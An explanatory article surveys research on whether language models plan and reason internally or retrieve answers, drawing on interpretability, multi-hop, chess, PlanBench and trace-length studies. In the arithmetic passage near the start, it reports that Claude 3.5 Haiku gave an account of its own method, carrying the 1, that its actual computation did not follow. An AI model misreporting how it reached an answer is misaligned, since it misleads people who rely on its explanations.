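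The graph for this prompt contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku no longer answered with a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer, so Haiku must have used the state as an intermediate result.

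Haiku also combines partial results in arithmetic. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used what amounts to a memorized addition table to get the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. The model was therefore retrieving and calculating in the same pass. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which the graph didn't contain.

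These examples show what Haiku can do, but not how often it does it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even those accounts cover only a small part of what the model computes.

### Facts without shortcuts

Researchers call each fact that a question requires a "hop", so the Dallas question has two. A right answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that the model combined the facts if it could have reached the answer another way. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly because it may have often seen Johansson's name with "United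 States", or by guessing a country that often hosts the Olympics. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

Another way to rule out memorized answers is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in extra training, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Since no text could have contained the answer, the successes are strong evidence that the models combined the facts. The failures show that a model can learn two facts and still be unable to use them together.

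The ability also seems to develop late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens. Every model was right at least 99% of the time when asked directly for a person's year of birth. When the models had to get the year through another person, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of the others performed close to random guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage.

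One possible reason is the order of the layers. If a model looks up the capital of Texas in an early layer but works out that Dallas is in Texas only in a later one, it identifies the state too late to look up its capital. It could then answer each question separately but fail the combined one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models retrieved the linking fact but their later layers often didn't use it. Layer order may not be the whole explanation, since *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models handle the hops in that order.

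### An answer given by the choice of language

In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) tested 18 models on 4,000 items that covered a wider range of reasoning. Each item combined a small problem with an unrelated task. For example, the model might have to do the task in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model had to solve the problem before writing its first word, because the language of the reply was the answer.

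GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75%, followed by Grok-2 with 67% and Llama 3.1 405B with 66%. Llama 4 Scout came last with 11.5%. The correct reply was never in English, so a model that always switched languages would have scored 100% without solving any of the problems. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran 800 items in which the correct reply was in English, and the models averaged 86.5%.

A model that always replied in English would score 100% on this control and 0% on the main test, so only good scores on both are evidence of reasoning. Llama 4 Scout's low score could come largely from a tendency to reply in English. GPT-4.5 is a more convincing case. In a separate test on sums, it averaged 95.4% and lost only 5.9 points as the sums grew larger. Even so, Hagendorff and Fabi say they can't reliably tell when a model falls back on rules of thumb. Most of their problems also need only a few steps,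 so the test shows little about longer chains of reasoning.

### How many steps can a model chain?

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", using facts chosen so that guessing a common answer would rarely work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that inferred Austin from Dallas, did very badly on the two-hop questions.

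| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Google's interface doesn't let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected and inflated the scores.

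The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini correctly answered only 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones. The filler contains no information about the answer, but the model still does its usual computation for each filler token, and the final token can use the results. Because the filler is part of the prompt, the model can process it in parallel, so it adds operations but not layers. The amount of computation behind a one-token answer therefore depends on the length of the whole prompt, which a user can increase without making the question harder.

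Models combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off. It used chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and removed any chain with an obvious shortcut. In one version, the model had to recall the facts, and the study counted only chains whose facts it could recall one at a time. In another, the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains as decoys.

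The paper gives detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. With two hops, they answered every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall the facts. With four or more hops, they got at most 12% right from recall. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi got 99% right with three hops, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. Chaining is therefore only part of the difficulty, and the rest comes from having to retrieve each fact from the parameters.

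OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) told Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to answer immediately, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. One question starts from a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The easiest version names the capital, Belgrade. Harder versions identify it by the river it lies on, then identify the river by another city on it, and finally identify that city as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

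| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so small differences, such as 70% versus 62%, may be due to chance. Subramani wrote 24 prompts in all and roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Neither model ever solved a puzzle that required working out a code from one example and using it to decode a message.

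Astra's design may be part of the reason. Subramani describes it as a looped transformer, which repeats layers as Huginn does, although Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* still refers to "architecture rumors". A loop would give the model another chance to look up a fact after computing an intermediate result. If the number of loops is fixed, the computation per token is still constant, but more of it happens in sequence.

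Tests on a broader range of tasks also show a jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without reasoning tokens. It measures each model's time horizon, which is the time people typically need for questions that the model gets right half the time. Subramani estimates a time horizon of two to three minutes for models before Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with large gains on tasks that need sequential steps. This estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used.

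A half-hour horizon doesn't mean that Astra takes as many steps as a person would in that time. Subramani thinks the chain questions Astra gets wrong would take people who knew the facts less than two minutes. A single pass can do a great deal of work in parallel and still have too few layers to complete a short chain.

Training a model to write reasoning traces doesn't seem to help it fit more steps into a single pass. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey (Hu, Gu et al., 2026), reports that reasoning models make effective use of about as many layers as the models they started from; their gains come from writing longer texts.

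### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one when it reached the end.

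Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features at the line break and activated one for "green", which made "green" much more likely as the last word. Making the same change at other tokens had no such effect. Suppressing only "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, which now led up to "habit", so the planned word affected the words before it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the activated word in 70% of cases.

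The researchers who studied the model Haiku found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the others or Haiku doesn't always plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar circuits in other language models and compares them with those in Haiku. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, reports more mixed results. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes and could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' internal numbers at the end of the first line. But when they swapped in numbers from another run, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on that information. A model can evidently contain information about a later word without using it to choose that word.

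Haiku chooses the rhyme in one pass at the line break, and later passes use the stored result to write the line. A model that writes a plan without a reasoning trace could likewise have chosen a later action before writing the first. But choosing a rhyme is much easier than planning in Blocksworld. Haiku needs one suitable word and a line that leads to it, and almost any sensible line will do. In Blocksworld, each action changes which actions are possible next, so knowing the goal isn't enough.

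### Strong chess without a search program

Chess is a better test of search, because a move that looks good now may lose to the opponent's reply. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to play without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion examples would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

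The network predicts the chance of winning separately for each legal move, about 30 per position, and the software picks the move with the highest chance. In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them by looking up stored answers.

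Skeptics can still describe this as compiled pattern recognition. Stockfish did the searching beforehand, and training turned the results into parameters that produce an estimate directly. The word "amortized" in the paper's title refers to much the same idea, that the computation for planning is done in advance, during training. The network may have learned which features of a position usually go with winning, without working out any line of play. This fits Kambhampati's view that training on solved planning problems turns planning into retrieval. It also fits Kahneman's decision to list a chess master's strong move under System 1.

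The network also plays worse than the program it learned from, so it evidently lacks some of what search contributes. In a tournament among engines, it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for that version of Stockfish. By the usual rating formula, it would score less than 10% of the points in a match between the two.

But the compiled reading is mainly about where the skill came from. It doesn't settle what the trained network does in a pass, because training could also compile a procedure that looks ahead. Playing strength isn't enough to tell whether the network looks ahead.

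### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the inside of a similar network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine that normally combines a network with a search program, but used only the part of the network that proposes moves. This part is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass.

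The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White puts a knight where a pawn can take it, the pawn takes it, and a white rook then gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter to its choice of the knight move.

To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly so that a different move was best. They then ran the model on the original position, but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered position. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of the player's next move, the effect was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The effect was small for most other squares, and even the most influential of them would, on average, have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

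Two further tests support this interpretation. One component of Leela's attention often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero had an effect that would be enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to read the later move's destination from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random parameters.

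Leela therefore looks ahead in these positions using the same amount of computation as in any other. However, the experiment covered only difficult puzzles that Leela got right, and followed a single line of play in each. It didn't test whether Leela compares different lines, as a search would.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good continuations. Disrupting the square of a later move in one continuation often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, though the signal was weak by then. But Cruz couldn't determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

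Leela sometimes finds the right move but doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the correct move but the final layer didn't, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Look-ahead appeared to work normally in the unsolved puzzles, but the later layers increasingly favored safe moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted Leela's internal numbers away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed.

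A network can find a solution and then discard it, which complicates any argument from wrong answers. The discarded solutions also show that Leela is far from principled reasoning in Kambhampati's sense. Nearly half of them led to checkmate, and about half of those were checkmates in two moves, which even a short search would find if it were reliable.

Language models do worse on the tests that come closest to search. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked for any point exactly two connections away from a given one. Unlike a chain of facts, this task has branches, and the model has to rule out points that are directly connected to the given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could name a direct neighbor at least 99% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. Choosing a point at random would be right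 about 14% of the time. The other 12 models showed the same pattern, including the largest, which had 2.8 trillion parameters.

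## Do planning tests show planning or retrieval?

Kambhampati bases his view that language models retrieve and don't plan partly on timing and partly on his group's tests of whether models' plans work. A plan can be checked without considering how long the model took to write it, so the tests could support his view even if the timing argument is wrong. They supported it strongly for the models of 2023 and early 2024, but they support it much less for the models of 2026.

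### How PlanBench works

A program generates PlanBench's random starting states and goals, and templates turn them into English. The model must write each action of its plan on its own line, and an answer counts as wrong if the software can't extract a plan from it.

Any valid plan passes, even a wasteful one. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, so it took six actions instead of four, but it still passed. A separate test asks for an optimal plan.

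Some of the benchmark's other tests don't require a plan. In one, the model gets a state and a sequence of actions and must predict the resulting state, which requires keeping track of changes but no search. GPT-4 got 191 of 600 right, slightly fewer than the 206 problems for which it wrote a valid plan after seeing one worked example. A system that planned by working out the effects of each action should do better at prediction than at planning. The comparison isn't exact, since a full description of a state leaves more room for slips than a short plan does, but the result is some evidence against the idea that GPT-4 was planning this way.

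### Changing the names

Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems as Blocksworld under different names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The facts are also renamed. A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and "harmony" replaces the empty hand. The prompt still gives every rule. For example, attacking an object requires harmony, as well as province and planet for that object. The six-step plan for the tower of A, B and C would start with "feast C from A" and end with "overcome A from B".

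The new names do not affect an ordinary planning program, which uses only the rules. Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved all 600 problems in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each. But a system that reconstructs likely answers from texts about blocks and towers can make little use of those texts when the words for blocks and towers are gone. A large drop in accuracy after renaming is therefore much more likely if a model retrieves answers than if it works from the rules.

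Another possible explanation for the drop is that strange wording makes a problem harder for anyone. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, most people fail to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers correctly, but most succeed when a rule of the same form is about the legal drinking age. Their failure on the abstract version doesn't show that they can't reason. Words such as "attack" may be worse than meaningless ones, because the solver has to ignore their associations. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made plans substantially better than the models of the time, but a fair comparison would also need people's scores on the renamed problems.

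Giving the model a glossary is one way to separate the two explanations. GPT-4 could translate between wordings and solve about 35% of the ordinary problems, so with a glossary it should have solved about 35% of the renamed ones if wording were the only obstacle. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 10%, so it evidently also had trouble combining translation with problem-solving, though it could do each separately.

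Later models do better with this kind of help. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, solved 60% of the problems in one renamed task, and 98% when asked to translate the names back into ordinary ones. Most of the model's difficulty with that task therefore came from the wording.

### From GPT-4 to the first reasoning models

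These figures are how many of 600 problems each of four models solved without a worked example in the prompt. The R1 figures come from Kambhampati and colleagues.

| Model | Year of release | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 587 | 317 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 582 | 256 |

Llama solved 166 more ordinary problems than GPT-4 but only four more renamed ones. Its advantage was tied to the familiar words, as the approximate-retrieval view predicts.

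The reasoning models did better, solving nearly all the ordinary problems and roughly half of the renamed ones. Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022, so o1-preview might have seen its vocabulary in training. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made another version with random strings for names, and o1-preview solved 224 of its 600 problems. Since the strings were new, the model must have derived those plans at least partly from the rules in the prompt. It may also have recognized the familiar structure of the problems despite the new names.

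Larger problems were much harder for it. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. A model that follows a correct method can still slip, and a longer plan gives it more chances to do so. But a constant rate of slips can't explain a fall this steep. Even if every problem in the original set had needed only two steps, the minimum, the same rate of slips would give this success rate on 40-step plans:

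0.978^(40/2) ≈ 64%

So either o1-preview had no method that extended to larger problems, or something stopped it from finishing. Valmeekam and colleagues saw some sign that it was stopped. The number of reasoning tokens rose with plan length and then leveled off, as if the early version they used had a limit.

They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a goal condition that contradicted the others. o1-preview correctly called 27 of them unsolvable. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it gave a full plan that couldn't work. With random names it recognized only 16% of the impossible problems, and it wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. This test is harder to pass by retrieval than ordinary planning, because an impossible problem looks almost the same as a solvable one. A program that searches all the arrangements of five blocks would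 get every case right.

### How 2026 models do

The ordinary half of PlanBench stopped being informative once o1-preview and R1 scored 97% or more. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced a harder test, and a 2026 revision added newer models. The test has 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, elevator scheduling and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some involve hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, so they were working on their own, in Kambhampati's sense. A second version of the test replaces every name with a random string.

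| System | Ordinary names | Random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The planner Scorpion Maidu, which won its track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had half an hour for each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu when the names in them were ordinary, and almost as many when the names were random. Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

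Random names don't hide a puzzle's structure, so a model could still recognize Blocksworld and draw on what it has read about it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces. The model consistently identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never identified the other four. If it depended on recognizing the puzzle, random names should have hurt it most on the four kinds it didn't identify. On those, it solved 141 problems with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, a loss of 5%. On the four it did identify, it went from 104 to 97, a loss of 7%. The model might have recognized more than its traces show, but this is still the best evidence so far that a language model can plan from rules alone.

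Other 2026 tests are less favorable. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time. They used Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without trained reasoning traces, and told it to return only the actions. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were badly formed or impossible after the replacements. With only 40 problems, the exact figures are uncertain, and the problems were easy, usually with plans of a few steps. Even so, the success rate fell more than it would have if the model had worked purely from the rules, and the model still solved 16 problems with no familiar names left, which it wouldn't have done by only retrieving answers about blocks.

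Some names also hurt performance much more than others. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities* reports that names selected to confuse a model sharply reduced the performance of two open reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b, especially in Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell only slightly with random strings, but it might fall further with names selected this way.

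### Retrieving a plan or retrieving a method

A model can also retrieve a method and apply it to a problem it has never seen. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems with the safe method of moving every block to the table first. Many textbooks describe this method, but none of them contains the plan for a particular set of 200 blocks.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues studied this more closely with Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In their problems, the model must build a new tower from blocks buried in different towers. The shortest plan is to uncover each block in turn and stack it, so finding it takes careful tracking but little search. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks. It also did so when the prompt described the towers as an abstract graph and the moves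 as changes to its connections, although it then began to fail at about 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150.

When Bohnet and colleagues put two of the needed blocks in each tower, the simple recipe no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still produced valid plans for about 58% of the problems, the same as before, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. (The paper's claim that the models match the optimum "with near-perfect precision" is therefore too strong.) It looks as though Gemini kept to a reliable method, or something like it, where a search would have found a shorter plan.

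Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. It does by PlanBench's definition, because the recipe always leads to the goal. The recipe also meets part of Kambhampati's standard for principled reasoning, because anyone can prove that it works. But the models don't follow it reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36 of the 45 elevator problems with ordinary names, while each of the three planning programs in the study solved all 45. Carrying one passenger at a time always gets everyone to the right floor, so a system that followed even that simple method without error would have solved them all.

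### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company was evaluating the model on open problems at the time, and presents ten further results. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One of the papers proves that no program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, an impossibility result of the same kind as Church and Turing's.

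Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that models have solved some open problems from single prompts. No training text contained the solutions, so the model can't have retrieved them as it might retrieve the reason manhole covers are round. It also doesn't seem to have relied on its questioner, as the horse Clever Hans did. The prompts Goldberg describes name the problem, sometimes include earlier work to build on, and include instructions to keep trying and check the results, but they don't contain the idea for the proof.

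But Goldberg also thinks a key ingredient is that the models have taken in all past mathematics, which no human can do. A new proof may largely combine known methods in a new way, and approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati uses the term, can produce new combinations. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems that OpenAI's model attempted at about 4,000, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. A system that makes many well-informed guesses and keeps the ones that pass a check would also succeed some of the time.

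Guessing is a better explanation for counterexamples, which can be lucky finds that are easy to confirm, than for general proofs, which need a long series of steps that all hold. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. It is harder to tell how much checking went on during the search. They report that 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten. A finished Lean proof doesn't show whether the model found the argument first or used Lean's error messages to repair a series of failed attempts.

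### Kambhampati and Bubeck on why the models succeed

Kambhampati doesn't dispute the results. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he says of the unit-distance proof, "We are in wondrous times." But he offers several explanations for the results that don't require the model to reason step by step.

The simplest explanation is that ordinary software often surrounds the model, guiding it and checking its output, as in Kambhampati's own LLM-Modulo proposal. For models that work alone, he still favors approximate retrieval, which he now places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, the trace adds text that makes a good answer more likely to come next, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. Training also helps. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so developers can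 reward a model for correct ones until it has absorbed what successful solutions look like. Kambhampati and colleagues call this compiling reasoning into retrieval in their earlier paper. They expect the compiled skill to fail on problems much larger than those in training, as happens when models multiply longer and longer numbers.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave Quanta Magazine the opposite view. He said that the unit-distance proof came from the model's own reasoning, without Lean, and that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He cited the published chain of thought as evidence, but according to the magazine, the published text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Bubeck also called Apple's 2025 study of reasoning models on puzzles wrong, and blamed its results on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Both men were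 answering the journalist, and neither directly addressed the other's argument.

If the model produced the unit-distance proof without an outside checker, as Bubeck says, then Kambhampati's first explanation doesn't apply, but his others could. A rewritten summary can't show what computation produced the proof, and a model trained on checked answers might reach it by planning or by retrieval.

In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues left open whether reasoning models depended so little on the content of their training data that they had moved beyond approximate retrieval. Renaming the terms in a puzzle measures that dependence directly. GPT-4 lost nearly all of its performance when the terms were renamed, while R1 lost 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. A model that has learned to plan with names it has never seen has the ability that Mystery Blocksworld was meant to test for. This holds even if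 developers trained it on renamed puzzles, as Kambhampati could object they may have.

His prediction about larger problems has held up better. Gemini failed more often on larger problems in the graph version, and it never matched the planning programs on the elevator problems. These results are good evidence that the models are unreliable planners, but weaker evidence that they only retrieve, because people who know a correct method also make more mistakes on longer problems.

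The renamed puzzles are better evidence about planning than the mathematical proofs, although the proofs are far more impressive. Each puzzle has a version with the same solution but different words, and a program checks every plan. An open problem has no such counterpart, so nobody can measure how much a proof relied on familiar material. Neither kind of evidence depends on how long the model takes to produce a token.

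## Do reasoning models take longer on problems that people find hard?

Reasoning models produce traces that vary greatly in length, so LeCun's 2024 statement that a language model spends as long on a simple question as on a complicated one is no longer true of them. Researchers have begun to compare the lengths of these traces with the time people need for the same problems.

LeCun's description fits the response times of GPT-4o, which answers directly, but not those of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* (2025) timed both on multiple-choice questions about oral and maxillofacial surgery. GPT-4o took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, with a median of 0.2 seconds for both right and wrong answers. o3 took 0.6 to 15.5 seconds, with a median of 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 for wrong ones.

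*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1 writes fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones, although it sometimes writes far too much for easy questions. Researchers would need to give models and people the same problems to find out whether both find the same ones complex.

### Seven tasks for people and DeepSeek-R1

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT did this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in November 2025. They used seven tasks:

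| Task | What a problem asks |
|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | Work out a sum written in digits |
| Verbal arithmetic | Work out a sum written in words |
| Syllogisms | Decide what follows from statements such as "all A are B" |
| Formal logic | Decide whether a set of statements is consistent |
| Relational reasoning | Combine comparisons, as in "A is above B, and B is above C" |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge what caused what in a short everyday story |
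| ARC | Find the rule that changes one colored grid into another, and apply it to a new grid |

The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For R1, they counted the tokens in the trace instead, because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem. Token counts are a good substitute for time because a model does nearly the same amount of computation for each token. Kambhampati used this near-constant computation per token to argue against reasoning, but it also lets researchers measure how much computation goes into an answer.

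One of the study's two comparisons is between problems within the same task. It tests, for example, whether R1 writes most on the syllogisms that take people longest. The correlation between human response time and the length of R1's reasoning trace averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points for all the problems lay on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relation. At 0.57, human response times account for about a third of the variation in trace length.

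Across tasks, the study compares averages, such as the average syllogism with the average sum. The correlation between people and R1 was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least thinking for both, and ARC took the most. Five other open reasoning models gave similar results. Fedorenko told MIT News that the agreement was "really quite striking" and that nobody had designed the models to work like people.

The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it is based on seven points, and one very demanding task, such as ARC, can raise such a correlation a great deal. But ARC doesn't explain the whole correlation. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) left ARC out because they consider it a test of visual and spatial skills, and still found a correlation of about 0.89 across the other six tasks using two of OpenAI's open models.

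Among those six, the intuitive problems took both people and models the longest, longer than formal logic. They are also short stories, which take time to read, so some of the agreement between people and models across tasks could come from the length of the text rather than the difficulty of the reasoning.

### Removing the effect of length

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) addressed this by measuring how much of the agreement remained after accounting for length. Abductive reasoning means choosing the explanation that best fits the evidence. Each of the 160 problems gave the beginning and end of a short story, with two sentences that might explain what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and by the end the performers have to make something look like part of the act. The better explanation is that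 Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

Arthur had 120 people answer 40 problems each. Their response times had a correlation of 0.67 with the length of the problem. To remove the effect of length, Arthur used it to predict how long people would take on each problem and how many tokens a model would write. Arthur then tested whether the model also wrote more than predicted on problems that took people longer than predicted. The result is called a partial correlation.

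For seven reasoning models, the figure ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step, scored lowest, at 0.20, but with 160 problems its gap with R1 was too small to be statistically reliable.

A single trace is also a noisy measure. When Arthur ran each problem through gpt-oss-20b 25 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and averaged the trace lengths, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging also raised the correlation for Qwen3-32B and probably for R1, though R1's improvement could be due to chance. The figures from single runs may therefore understate how closely models and people agree.

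Arthur chose abductive problems partly because their form doesn't show how hard they are. With syllogisms, a model might have learned that "some A are not B" tends to come with long solutions, and so produce more text whenever those words appear. Nothing in the wording of the story about Alec marks it as hard. The models and people also tended to get the same problems wrong. People answered 82.5% correctly on the problems that R1 got right, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing.

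### Setting the difficulty in advance

These studies all measure a problem's difficulty by how long people needed to solve it. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) instead sets the difficulty beforehand. Participants saw two made-up social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each post had a topic, replies, a number of likes and an author with a race and gender, and it could also contain a slur. The choice is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other contains none. It is harder when both contain the same slur, because people have to look at the other details.

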